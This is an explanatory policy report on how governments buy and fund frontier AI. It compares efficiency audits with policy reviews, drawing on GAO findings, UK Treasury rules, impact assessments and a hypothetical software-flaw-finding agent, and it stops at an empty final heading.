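# How governments should review the purchase and funding of frontier AI

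## What do governments buy and fund, and who checks it?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI available at a given time, together with the systems that companies and agencies build on it. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These are the most advanced "foundation models", a term that the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, uses for models that developers train on large datasets and customers can apply to many tasks. Governments obtain frontier AI through acquisition and public funding. In acquisition, an agency buys or licenses a product or service. In public funding, the state pays for the development of AI, or for the machines it runs on, through grants, computing sites or shares in companies.

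Approving the purchase of a frontier model decides little about how it will be used, because the model, unlike a payroll system, has no fixed purpose. US defence and security agencies have reportedly used Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and an office worker could use the same models to shorten a memo.

The supplier also keeps changing the product. Officials at the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, test leading models repeatedly, partly to learn whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. They described this testing for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. Access can also stop suddenly. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic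 models in June 2026, the company disabled both for every customer until the department lifted the restriction later that month.

Finally, nobody knows all of a model's abilities at signing. Government standards officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist. In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A department that had signed with the company the summer before could hardly have written requirements that called for that ability or ruled it out. Cloud software also changes after purchase, so the difference is partly one of degree. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out that administrators can trace an odd result from a conventional database step by step, whereas an AI system's reasoning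 may be hard to explain or even reproduce.

### The routes money takes

The simplest purchase is an order from a catalogue. GSA runs one for the whole US government, with approved vendors and prices negotiated in advance, and agencies use it to buy office furniture as well as software. In August 2025, GSA added ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency for a year (GSA, 2025). The catalogue had previously listed it at $191 per user, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for the catalogue's AI offers, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*.

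Charges by use are now replacing those introductory prices. The OpenAI agreement that GSA announced for October 2026 runs for 27 months, has no minimum order, and takes 50% off the price of tokens, the small units of text that suppliers use to measure and bill usage. Anthropic followed with 40% off, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, which also cites a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that such pricing makes costs hard to predict.

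When the catalogue doesn't meet its needs, an agency can write a tailored contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for federal purchases. It can set a fixed price if it knows what it wants, or reimburse the vendor's costs if it doesn't. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a tailored contract for a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking, after considering catalogue and other offers. Direct contracts with frontier developers can be very small. The State Department's 2026 award to Anthropic was $18,960, and the Congressional Research Service found no other government contract with the company on USAspending.gov, the public database of federal spending. Agencies also get access to models through other firms. The FBI relies on its cloud providers because it finds the developers' own prices high, its chief AI officer said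 in FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

Other transaction agreements (OTAs) lie outside the general rulebook. Congress gave this power to the Pentagon's advanced research agency in 1989 and later extended it to the whole Department of Defense (DOD). Instead of standard clauses, the two sides negotiate terms from scratch, which can attract companies that avoid government work because of its accounting rules, its delays or its claims on intellectual property. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) sets out the legal conditions. DOD may use an OTA for a prototype only if at least one of these holds:

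- a "nontraditional" defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part;
- all significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- government and industry share the cost in a specified way;
- a senior procurement executive approves the project because of exceptional circumstances.

The term "nontraditional" is broad enough to include Microsoft. A "prototype" can be a new military application of a commercial product, so existing AI models can qualify. If DOD chose the participants competitively and the prototype succeeds, DOD may give them the production work without a new competition.

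In July 2025 DOD made four such awards, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. DOD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) said the money would go towards "agentic" workflows, in which AI carries out a chain of steps by itself. CDAO announced the awards as contracts, but GAO identifies them as OTAs. A ceiling is the most that DOD may pay, so the four awards commit it to at most $800 million in total, and possibly far less. In May 2026 DOD announced further agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. It did not disclose the payments, and an official told reporters that some companies had active contracts while others were still waiting for formal ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026).

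DOD committed $1.8 billion through OTAs in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal year 2024. Since March 2025, they have been its default for programmes on its software acquisition track. OTAs give DOD more flexibility than standard contracts but less insight into contractors' costs. GAO also found that DOD does not know how many of its prototypes lead to production, because it does not track the standard contracts that follow from them.

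Public funding differs from purchasing because the state has no finished product to inspect. A research grant pays for work whose results are uncertain. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced $75 million for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, to build open models for science, and the chipmaker Nvidia added $77 million. A state can also pay for a computing site. The British government put £225 million into Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that fully opened in July 2025. A state can also become a part-owner of a company. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9% stake in Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel was already due to receive as grants. Intel makes chips, not frontier models, but the deal shows how a state can fund a company as a shareholder, without receiving a product that it could accept or reject.

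### The life of a purchase

US auditors divide a purchase into the periods before, during and after the contract is awarded. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, set duties for each period in an April 2025 memorandum on buying AI. The table shows the stages of a purchase and the points at which someone can examine it.

| Stage | What the agency decides | Where a check can occur |
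|---|---|---|
| Need | Which problem to solve, and whether AI suits it | Senior officials and budget staff can question the aim or the money before any vendor has a stake |
| Market research | Which products exist and who sells them | Legal, privacy, security and technical staff can compare the options |
| Solicitation | What to ask of vendors | Requirements on performance, clear licences, transparent prices and moving data to another supplier |
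| Award | Whom to pay, and on what terms | Trials of the proposed system; contract terms on government data, intellectual property and vendor lock-in |
| Authorization to operate | Whether the system may go live | A designated official accepts or refuses the risk |
| Monitoring | Whether it still works as promised | Repeated tests, ideally on data that the vendor has never seen |
| Renewal or exit | Whether to extend, replace or stop | Comparison of results with cost; recovery of data and rights |

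OMB's memorandum calls on agencies to settle terms on data and vendor lock-in and to obtain an authorization before use, but it only encourages them to test a system before awarding a contract. It calls for more documentation when a use is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights or safety.

Not every purchase goes through every stage. GSA once bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA's requirements had not called for, so the AI never went through the check on need. When an agency orders from a catalogue, whoever negotiated the catalogue has already written much of the solicitation and set many of the terms. The federal disaster agency used an existing contract to meet a deadline, and its officials told GAO that they then could not require the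 vendor to test the product after award. At VA, a late check led officials to retire the agency's survey tool in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

### Who does the checking

The contracting officer, who has the legal power to sign for the government, is usually closest to the deal. The officer chooses the route, judges whether the price is reasonable and negotiates the terms. Vendors of commercial products generally don't have to certify their costs, so the officer judges the price mainly against the market. Under an OTA, the officer must also decide which protections to include at all.

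Budget offices work earlier and on larger sums. OMB reviews agencies' requests before they go to Congress, writes government-wide rules on AI and collects agencies' lists of their AI uses. The US budget process begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, as Brookings notes, so agencies have to request money for models that developers have not yet released.

Technical evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves. Some work inside the buying agency, and others work for specialist bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the UK's AI Security Institute. The UK institute reported in December 2025 that safeguards were improving but that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Evaluators' results inform decisions that other people usually make. A presidential order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which government and industry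 would evaluate frontier models together.

An inspector general is an independent watchdog within a department who can investigate fraud and waste there and who reports to the department's head and to Congress. DOD's inspector general examined OTAs and found, as GAO did, that poor data limited what the department knew about its own agreements.

Audit institutions such as GAO and the UK's National Audit Office are outside the departments and can compare them, but mostly after spending decisions have been made. GAO's audit of AI purchases ran from October 2024 to April 2026. It examined 13 purchases in depth, all under contracts and agreements signed by February 2025, so it covered the July 2025 awards in little detail. Auditors can recommend changes but cannot compel agencies to make them. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting federal AI requirements. By July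 2025 agencies had carried out four of them, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

A legislature has more power than any of these bodies, since it can refuse to authorize or fund a programme. In the US, Congress authorizes programmes in one kind of law and funds them in another. It can also hold hearings, require disclosure and request audits. GAO, for example, examined AI purchases at the request of members of Congress.

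Courts act only when somebody sues, and they rule on whether the government acted lawfully. In February 2026, after a dispute over how DOD could use Claude, the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and DOD designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. A federal court in California struck down one designation in August. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which left DOD free to remove the company's products from its systems. Neither court had to decide whether DOD should have bought Claude. Lawsuits can also make documents public. The news site The Intercept sued for records of DOD's dealings with the four companies that won awards in July 2025, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports on the records the site obtained.

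### How much governments use and spend

Most US civilian agencies must list their AI uses every year. The lists for 2025 contain about 3,600 uses. Brookings puts the rise over 2024 at 69%, while Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts it at 105%, because Brookings starts from a 2024 total of roughly 2,100 and Global Government Forum from 1,757. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to a change in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Excluding NASA, agencies still added about 1,000 uses.

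The lists also undercount AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) allows agencies to report everyday commercial AI products in consolidated form, so they need not list each use of an office chatbot separately. The lists go out of date quickly, too. The FBI disclosed 50 uses in January 2026 and later that year mentioned 139 approved uses. The public count excludes DOD and the intelligence agencies. It is unclear how much of the total is frontier AI, though generative AI, which produces text or images, has grown fastest. Its uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025).

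Contract data cover DOD and show how much the public lists miss. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza) counted $7.2 billion in committed AI spending for 2026, up from $675 million for 2024. The contracts' potential value, if agencies use them in full, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion, and DOD accounted for 98.9% of it. Those totals cover all kinds of AI, and the largest vendors include Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton, which build systems for agencies and do not develop frontier models. Much of the potential value depends on later orders or on the vendor's costs, so the committed sum better reflects what the government is buying.

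Federal funding for AI research, by contrast, has fallen. Budget documents put it at $1.8 billion for fiscal year 2026, down from an estimated $2.3 billion the year before, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026). Companies invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024.

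## How does an efficiency review differ from a policy review?

An efficiency review takes a government's stated aim as given and checks whether the government is meeting it at a reasonable cost. A policy review checks whether the government should pursue that aim, or hold a capability at all, and within what limits. Suppose a tax authority buys an AI model to choose which returns its inspectors examine. An efficiency reviewer compares the extra tax collected with the price of the model. A policy reviewer considers whether a model should choose whom the state investigates, and what taxpayers can do when it wrongly selects their return.

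Ministers and legislators can consider both efficiency and policy. Auditors and the officials who approve spending have much less freedom to do so, so a favourable audit is weak evidence that the government should have bought the product.

### What auditors may question

An efficiency review covers the three criteria by which public auditors commonly judge spending: economy, efficiency and effectiveness. The National Audit Office's *General principles* defines economy as minimising the cost of resources, efficiency as the relationship between outputs and the resources that produce them, and effectiveness as the relationship between intended and actual results. If a department buys a model to draft replies to benefit claimants, an auditor would look at the price of each licence (economy), the number of letters staff send per hour of work (efficiency) and whether claimants get correct answers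 sooner (effectiveness).

Judging effectiveness comes closest to judging policy, but the auditor measures results against what the department intended. If the department wanted fewer phone calls, and calls fell because people gave up, an auditor who kept strictly to that aim would have to call the model effective.

In the UK, section 6 of the National Audit Act 1983 lets the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office (NAO), examine how economically, efficiently and effectively departments use their resources. It does not entitle the auditor to "question the merits of the policy objectives of any department, authority or body". For a department, "policy" includes any government policy that relates to its functions, so the auditor can't question the merits of a cabinet decision by treating it as separate from the department's own aims.

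The National Audit Office (NAO) cannot question the merits of a department's policy objectives. It has a legal right to see documents, and can report to the House of Commons that a department never defined its objectives, overlooked a cheaper way of reaching them or failed to reach them. If the Ministry of Defence bought an AI system for selecting targets, the NAO could report that the system misidentified vehicles and cost twice the estimate, but not that the ministry should not have such a system.

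The provisions that set out GAO's main duties contain no such limit. The U.S. Code requires GAO to investigate all matters related to the use of public money and to help Congress decide whether agencies have spent it "economically and efficiently". On its own initiative or when Congress asks, GAO must also evaluate the results of programmes that the government carries out "under existing law". Under the same section of the U.S. Code, a committee can have GAO help it set out a programme's goals.

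US audit standards also allow auditors to ask wider questions. The Air Force Audit Agency's *Performance/Operational Audits* lists "prospective analyses", which look at possible future events and choices, among the aims of a performance audit. The ACE Project reproduces what appears to be an older version of the US standards, which let auditors assess whether a programme's objectives were "proper, suitable, or relevant". The NAO could not ask that about a department's policy. GAO can therefore come much closer to a policy review than the NAO can, especially if a congressional committee wants one.

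Existing law still sets the limits of most of GAO's work. GAO's *Performance Audit Discussion* (2021) reminds auditors that officials must serve the public ethically and equitably as well as economically, but within the "statutory boundaries" of the programme. Those boundaries are a useful standard when Congress has defined a programme in detail, but much less useful when a department buys a general-purpose model under broad purchasing powers, because the only specific aim on record may be the one the department wrote for itself.

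### When an official objects to the spending

British departments also have a check before the money goes out. The Treasury appoints the top civil servant in each department as its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* tells accounting officers to test significant proposals against four standards:

- Regularity: the spending has a legal basis and the necessary approval from Parliament and the Treasury.
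- Propriety: it meets high standards of public conduct and respects commitments to Parliament.
- Value for money: compared with the alternatives, including doing nothing, it delivers "the stated policy objectives" at good value for the public purse as a whole.
- Feasibility: the department can carry it out accurately, sustainably and on time with the resources it has.

The value-for-money test is an efficiency review because it starts from objectives that someone else has stated. The propriety test also covers ethics and what Parliament would expect. But an accounting officer who thinks a policy is unwise, yet finds that it meets all four standards, has no formal ground for objecting.

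If a proposal fails a standard and the department can't fix it, the accounting officer must ask the minister for a written order to proceed, known as a ministerial direction. The accounting officer must then follow the direction and send the papers to the Comptroller and Auditor General, the Treasury and two committees of MPs. The department publishes the exchange unless the public interest requires confidentiality. A direction records that the minister overrode the objection, but it does not make unlawful spending lawful. If the government later changes or extends the project, the accounting officer must consider whether a new direction is necessary.

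The British government's purchase of a stake in OneWeb, a satellite broadband company, shows how the procedure applies to a new technology. OneWeb was in US bankruptcy proceedings in 2020 when ministers considered investing up to $500 million. Sam Beckett, the business department's acting permanent secretary, wrote in *OneWeb request for ministerial direction* (2020) that the government could earn a 20% return in one scenario, but that the central case was marginal and the whole investment could be lost. The UK Space Agency thought OneWeb would probably need more money. The Treasury had not carried out a full business case or considered whether another investment would do better. Beckett could not confirm value for money and asked for a direction, but acknowledged that the minister could take "wider considerations" into account.

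The minister, Alok Sharma, gave the direction the same day. His letter, *OneWeb ministerial direction* (2020), cites advice that the investment would make money even on much more cautious projections, and lists its strategic benefits in almost the same words as Beckett's letter. It does not explain how those benefits compared with the risk of a total loss. The two letters show who made the decision and which objection the minister overrode, but they contain very little policy reasoning. MPs on the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee questioned satellite experts about the purchase only after the government had announced it.

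Directions are also an imperfect public record. In a parliamentary answer from March, a Treasury minister said that the government does not publish information on confidential directions (Parallel Parliament, *Ministerial Powers*, 2026). The Institute for Government, a think tank, found that some other directions became public only after many months, and that the large number issued during the pandemic risked reducing scrutiny of each one.

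A strategic purchase may not need a ministerial direction. HM Treasury's *DAO0325 Government Investment*, a guidance letter, allows an accounting officer to find value for money where strategic benefits that nobody can price make up for low measurable ones. The officer must still judge how large and how certain those benefits are. This is sensible, since defence and security purchases would otherwise repeatedly fail the value-for-money test. But it also lets an official decide part of a question that belongs to ministers, and if the purchase meets every standard, there is no objection to publish.

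### Where impact assessments fit

Several governments require agencies to study the harm an AI system could do before they use it. These impact assessments cover much more than cost, but they mostly start from a purpose the agency has already chosen.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment applies to automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes these as decisions that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. The department answers a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on measures to reduce it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score sets the system's impact level, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt. The department must publish the results before the system goes into production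 and complete a new assessment after a significant modification.

The Canadian questionnaire includes a question about why the department wants to automate, but a weak answer does not stop the project. The riskiest projects were the main exception. Before the government amended the rules in June 2025, a system at the highest of the four impact levels needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, which was closer to a policy review.

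In the European Union, Article 27 of the AI Act will require public bodies to assess effects on fundamental rights before they first use most of the stand-alone systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They will have to describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm, how people will oversee it and what they will do if harm occurs. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed the obligations for these systems to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

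The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which keeps this exclusion. Because of the word "exclusively", if an intelligence service and an immigration office use the same general-purpose model, the exclusion covers only the intelligence service's use.

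In the US, OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 governs how agencies use AI, and its companion, M-25-22, governs how they buy it. Before a "high-impact" use begins, M-25-21 requires the agency to test the system and write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone who did not develop the system has to review it, and an official has to accept the risk. The agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. National security systems are exempt.

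The US assessment is the broadest of the three because it covers harm, benefit and cost. An agency that has to write down the expected benefit may discover that the benefit is small. But the agency itself chooses the purpose, writes the assessment and accepts the risk. An outsider who thinks the government should not use AI for that purpose has no formal role in the decision.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

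Congress once had a specialist body for that kind of question, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. Its staff consulted outside experts and affected groups, then described several policy options and their consequences, generally without recommending one.

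The Office's work on missile defence shows what a policy review could add to an audit. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, partly based in space. An auditor could have compared the programme's costs with its budget. The Office instead studied whether such a defence could work and how it might affect the risk of nuclear war. In 1988 it warned that the software, which nobody could test under real conditions, might fail catastrophically the first time it was needed. That gave members of Congress a reason to doubt the programme's aim, even if the Pentagon managed the money well.

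A new Republican majority ended the Office's funding in 1995 as part of cuts to Congress's own budget. Critics complained that its studies took too long and overlapped with the work of other bodies. Congress never repealed the law that created the Office, so it could reopen the Office by funding it again.

GAO has since taken over part of the work. It began with a pilot technology assessment in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Its assessments also offer policy options. The Congressional Research Service provides background and legal analysis. A committee worried about a particular AI purchase can still get expert help, but it has to ask for it, and the agency making the purchase doesn't have to wait for the answer.

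### One purchase under both reviews

Suppose a government plans to spend $200 million over four years on an AI agent that finds flaws in software, with the stated aim of defending government networks. The agent reads code, tries out possible attacks and sends each confirmed flaw to engineers for repair. This purchase is hypothetical, but the capability exists, and Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because of it.

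| Subject | Questions in an efficiency review | Questions in a policy review |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Will the agent reduce successful attacks on government networks? | Should the government hold a tool that could also break into other people's systems? |
| Alternatives | Could human testers or a rival product do the same job for less? | Could the government protect its networks without acquiring this ability? |
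| Results | How many flaws do engineers repair before attackers use them? | What must the government do when it finds a flaw in software that the public also uses? |
| Users | Do staff have the skills to run the agent and check its findings? | Which agencies may use it, on whose systems and with whose permission? |
| Failure | Does the supplier pay if the agent performs badly? | What damage could follow if someone stole the agent or its findings, and who would answer for it? |
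| Exit | Can the government change supplier at a reasonable cost? | What would lead the government to narrow or withdraw its permission? |

Trials suggest that the agent would find 20,000 serious flaws over the four years at $10,000 each, compared with $25,000 each for human testers. But finding a flaw protects people only once someone repairs it. If the engineers can repair only 8,000 in that time, the agent costs $25,000 per repaired flaw, the same as a human team whose findings they could repair in full. The government would also hold a list of 12,000 unrepaired weaknesses in its own networks, which would be useful to an intruder.

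Now suppose the government can repair all 20,000 flaws with its existing staff. The purchase would easily pass the efficiency review, but it could still fail the policy review if the contract allows any agency to use the agent on any system. An intelligence service could use the same licence to look for ways into foreign networks, or into phones at home, even if no minister or legislator had considered whether it should. An auditor who measured the purchase only against its stated aim would miss this, because network defence would be getting better and cheaper.

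A purchase can also pass the policy review and fail the efficiency review. The legislature might debate the purchase, limit the agent to government networks, require prompt warnings to software makers and demand a record of every use. The purchase would fail the efficiency review if the engineers could still repair only 8,000 flaws, or if a tool the government already owned found nearly as many. The government would have good reason to want the capability, but not to pay $200 million for this version of it.

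Impact assessments might not catch the policy failure. Canada's questionnaire would probably not apply, because a report of a coding error is not an administrative decision. Searching for software flaws is not one of the fields that trigger the EU's assessment. The US rules might apply if the agent's findings directly determined how the government ran critical infrastructure, but not if the agent were part of a national security system. All three assessments are best suited to systems that help decide what happens to particular people, such as benefit claimants or job applicants, whereas the larger risk with this agent is what else its owner could do with it.

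### Should the two reviews stay separate?

Auditors have practical reasons to stay out of policy. The NAO tries to agree the text of its value-for-money reports with the accounting officers concerned, so that MPs on the Public Accounts Committee can work from undisputed facts. A department that expected the auditor to attack its policy would have good reason to dispute the text. The auditor would also have to take sides on matters such as surveillance and war, where accounting expertise is little help. These are strong reasons not to let the NAO rule on whether the government should own a tool that can break into computers, but they give little reason to stop someone else from doing so before the government signs a contract.

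Another argument for separation is that elected politicians should decide policy. Civil Service World, a trade publication, argues that only a minister has the democratic mandate to take risks with public money. An official should not be able to veto a legal defence purchase just because they dislike the government's foreign policy. But ministers can only take responsibility for a decision if they know there is one to make. A minister who approves "network defence" without hearing what else the agent can do has not really accepted responsibility for its other uses.

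The argument for speed is harder to dismiss, because suppliers release new models every few months and attackers don't wait for a committee to finish its report. The UK government's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* argues that consultation has become an industry of "dither and delay", and that ministers should normally decide and then act. The OneWeb letters give that view some support, since the official's objection and the minister's answer carry the same date. But in that haste, the decision went ahead without a full business case. Governments usually need longer to assess whether a policy decision is wise than the day it can take to record one.

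The best argument for combining the two reviews is that a cheap purchase can set policy by default. A $1 order for ChatGPT Enterprise would fall below any spending threshold, however sensitive the work that staff then did with it. Once staff have built their routines around the product, later policy reviewers have to consider how much removing it would disrupt that work. DOD and Anthropic argued over the permitted uses of Claude after the department had adopted it, when both sides had much more to lose.

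The UK Treasury recognises part of this problem. Its *DAO 02/26 letter* (2026) lists procurements that set no minimum spend but bind the government to particular terms among the commitments that can require Treasury consent. A framework agreement for AI with no minimum order fits that description well.

These arguments suggest that auditors should continue to judge cost and results, while ministers or legislators should decide whether the government ought to have the capability. The policy decision should come before the contract, and the people making it should see the technical and cost evidence. If the efficiency review comes first and nobody schedules the policy review, officials can easily treat a good price as approval to go ahead.

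### When a purchase needs policy review

A government can't hold a policy review for every AI purchase. US agencies alone list thousands of AI uses, and many AI tools do routine office work. Price is a poor way to choose which purchases to review, because a tool's cost has little to do with its consequences.

Existing British rules offer a better model. A department must get the Treasury's consent for any "novel, contentious or repercussive" spending, whatever its size and even if it appears to be good value. Repercussive spending sets a precedent or creates pressure to spend elsewhere. Under HM Treasury guidance, a significant change in the scale or scope of an existing activity is likely to be novel, and spending is more likely to be contentious when a department uses its powers in a way Parliament did not expect.

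The Treasury's rule has a gap where AI is concerned. Using new technology to deliver an existing service does not necessarily require consent, so a department could describe the flaw-finding agent as a better way of doing the security testing it already does. The test should therefore look at what a product enables the government to do, as well as at the service named in the request. A purchase needs policy review, whatever its price, if at least one of these statements is true:

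- It gives the government a significant new power over people, or a new ability to cause serious harm.
- The product has a second, more dangerous use that the stated aim does not mention and the contract does not prevent.
- It will help decide whom the state investigates, detains, attacks or refuses a benefit, and no law or earlier policy decision covers that use of AI.
- The decision would be hard to reverse, because of vendor lock-in, loss of control over sensitive data or terms that later contracts are likely to copy.
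- The agency relies on a legal power that the legislature granted without having anything like this capability in mind.
- A new use, a new group of users or a new version of the model makes one of these statements true of a product that the government already has.

The building-maintenance software that GSA received with a chatbot it had not requested would probably meet none of these conditions. An office subscription for drafting memos would not meet them either, unless an agency began using it to rank asylum claims. The flaw-finding agent meets the first two regardless of its price.

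The review need not always be long. At a minimum, someone with political responsibility should state in writing what the government may and may not use the product for, and why the benefits justify the risks. Auditors could then measure the purchase against a clearer aim. Even the NAO could report that a department had used the product outside those limits, because it would not have to question whether the limits were right.

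## What have audits of AI purchases found?

Auditors have found agencies signing AI contracts without the data rights, tests or price terms they later needed, and then keeping no record of what went wrong. Most of the evidence comes from one US study published by GAO in April 2026. Auditors have learned much less about whether the AI was worth its price.

### The rules for buying AI

GAO compared the problems it found against the main US government rules on buying AI, OMB's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The memorandum applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts that they extend after that. It exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

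Before awarding a contract, the agency must bring together staff from purchasing, security, privacy, law, budgeting and other relevant fields. They list the risks, identify the system's likely uses and make a first judgement on whether any of them is high-impact. Where practicable, the agency should also see the product work in realistic conditions before it asks for bids.

When awarding a contract, the agency must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". This condition is loose enough that GAO lists such testing as something OMB encourages rather than requires. The contract must permanently bar the vendor from training commercial models on the agency's non-public data unless the agency explicitly consents. It must also let the agency regularly check the system with test data that the vendor can't see.

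OMB encourages, but does not require, agencies to make vendors meet a performance standard before they release a new version, or go back to the old version if the new one falls short. This may be the memorandum's most useful clause for frontier models, because developers replace them every few months.

After an agency awards a contract, an official must authorize the system before it goes live, and the agency must watch for new risks. The agency should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the system, and periodically compare the system's value with its running costs. If it chooses not to extend the contract, it should immediately start recovering its data and anything the vendor has built from that data.

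### GAO's 13 purchases

GAO studied 13 purchases in depth: four at DOD, four at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), three at VA and two at GSA. It analysed 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials in charge. GAO chose the purchases for their variety, so the findings can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is across other purchases. All the contracts predate M-25-22, so the study can't show whether the memorandum works. Only four of the 13 products use generative AI. The others include software that detects seizures and a system that matches travellers' faces at airports.

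To identify common problems, GAO also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce. It took the difficulties that most of the five agencies had raised, sorted them into six areas and confirmed that all five agencies faced them:

- finding technical experts;
- protecting government data and intellectual property;
- fitting slow purchasing procedures to fast-moving technology;
- defining requirements and contract terms;
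- testing products before and after award;
- understanding prices and total costs.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, bought software that uses aerial images to assess damage to buildings after a disaster. State officials and other federal agencies could have used the results, but FEMA could not share them because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it signed the contract.

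FEMA also bought a generative AI tool to help communities write plans for reducing damage from natural hazards. Because it bought the tool under an existing contract, FEMA could not require testing after award. By February 2026 FEMA had retired both products.

DOD's Maven programme, which analyses images to identify potential targets for people to assess, began without well-defined requirements because the department wanted the technology quickly. Officials then found they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables, and they have been adding performance measures to later contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts so they could test the products before making larger commitments.

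The Army received a proposal to license AI for targeting on its XM-30 combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year. Licences for the fleet would have cost over $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected the proposal and is looking for cheaper terms. Other costs are harder to see before signing. Officials on another Army programme told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the computing it will need for years afterwards.

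GAO's main finding was that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. M-25-22 directs agencies to share what they learn through an online library run by GSA, but their own policies did not require anyone to write it down. When VA retired its tool for finding signs of suicidal thinking in survey answers, officials did not document the lessons, although VA had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. FEMA officials noticed that the damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling and told the vendor, but they left no record for colleagues who might use the same contract elsewhere.

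Officials at every agency in the study said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. GAO recommended that all four agencies require officials to collect lessons from these purchases, and all four agreed. Doing so costs little and should help most with contract terms, since a clause on data rights can work for many products, while notes on a particular model's errors will go out of date sooner.

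### What vendors disclose

An agency that can't test a product has to rely on what the vendor tells it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a form that US state and local governments use to collect this information. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public bodies, created the form, which contains 23 open questions for vendors on topics such as a system's purpose, training data and performance.

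The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers separately scored the forms on a three-point scale for how much they disclosed, then settled their disagreements. A poor product could therefore score well if its vendor described it fully.

Vendors explained the purpose of their products much better than how they had built or tested them. Of the 39 forms, 16 got the top score for describing intended use and its limits, while 22 got the lowest score for describing training data. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. One vendor reported 90% accuracy in internal testing, which means little to a buyer who doesn't know what the test contained.

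The interviews help explain these gaps. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable register, so vendors treat them partly as advertisements. A frank account of a product's weaknesses could also help a competitor. Some buyers weren't looking for technical detail. One city official wanted to know how a product would solve the problem and didn't care how it worked. Others found the forms useful as a list of things to ask about in later meetings.

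The vendors the researchers interviewed had at most 200 staff, so the results may not apply to companies such as OpenAI or Google. But many agencies buy frontier AI through smaller firms that build products on other companies' models, and those firms may not know much about the training data themselves. M-25-22 directs agencies to require enough information from vendors to complete an impact assessment for high-impact uses. The findings of Kuehnert and colleagues give agencies good reason to check that information with their own tests.

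### From $1 a year to paying by the token

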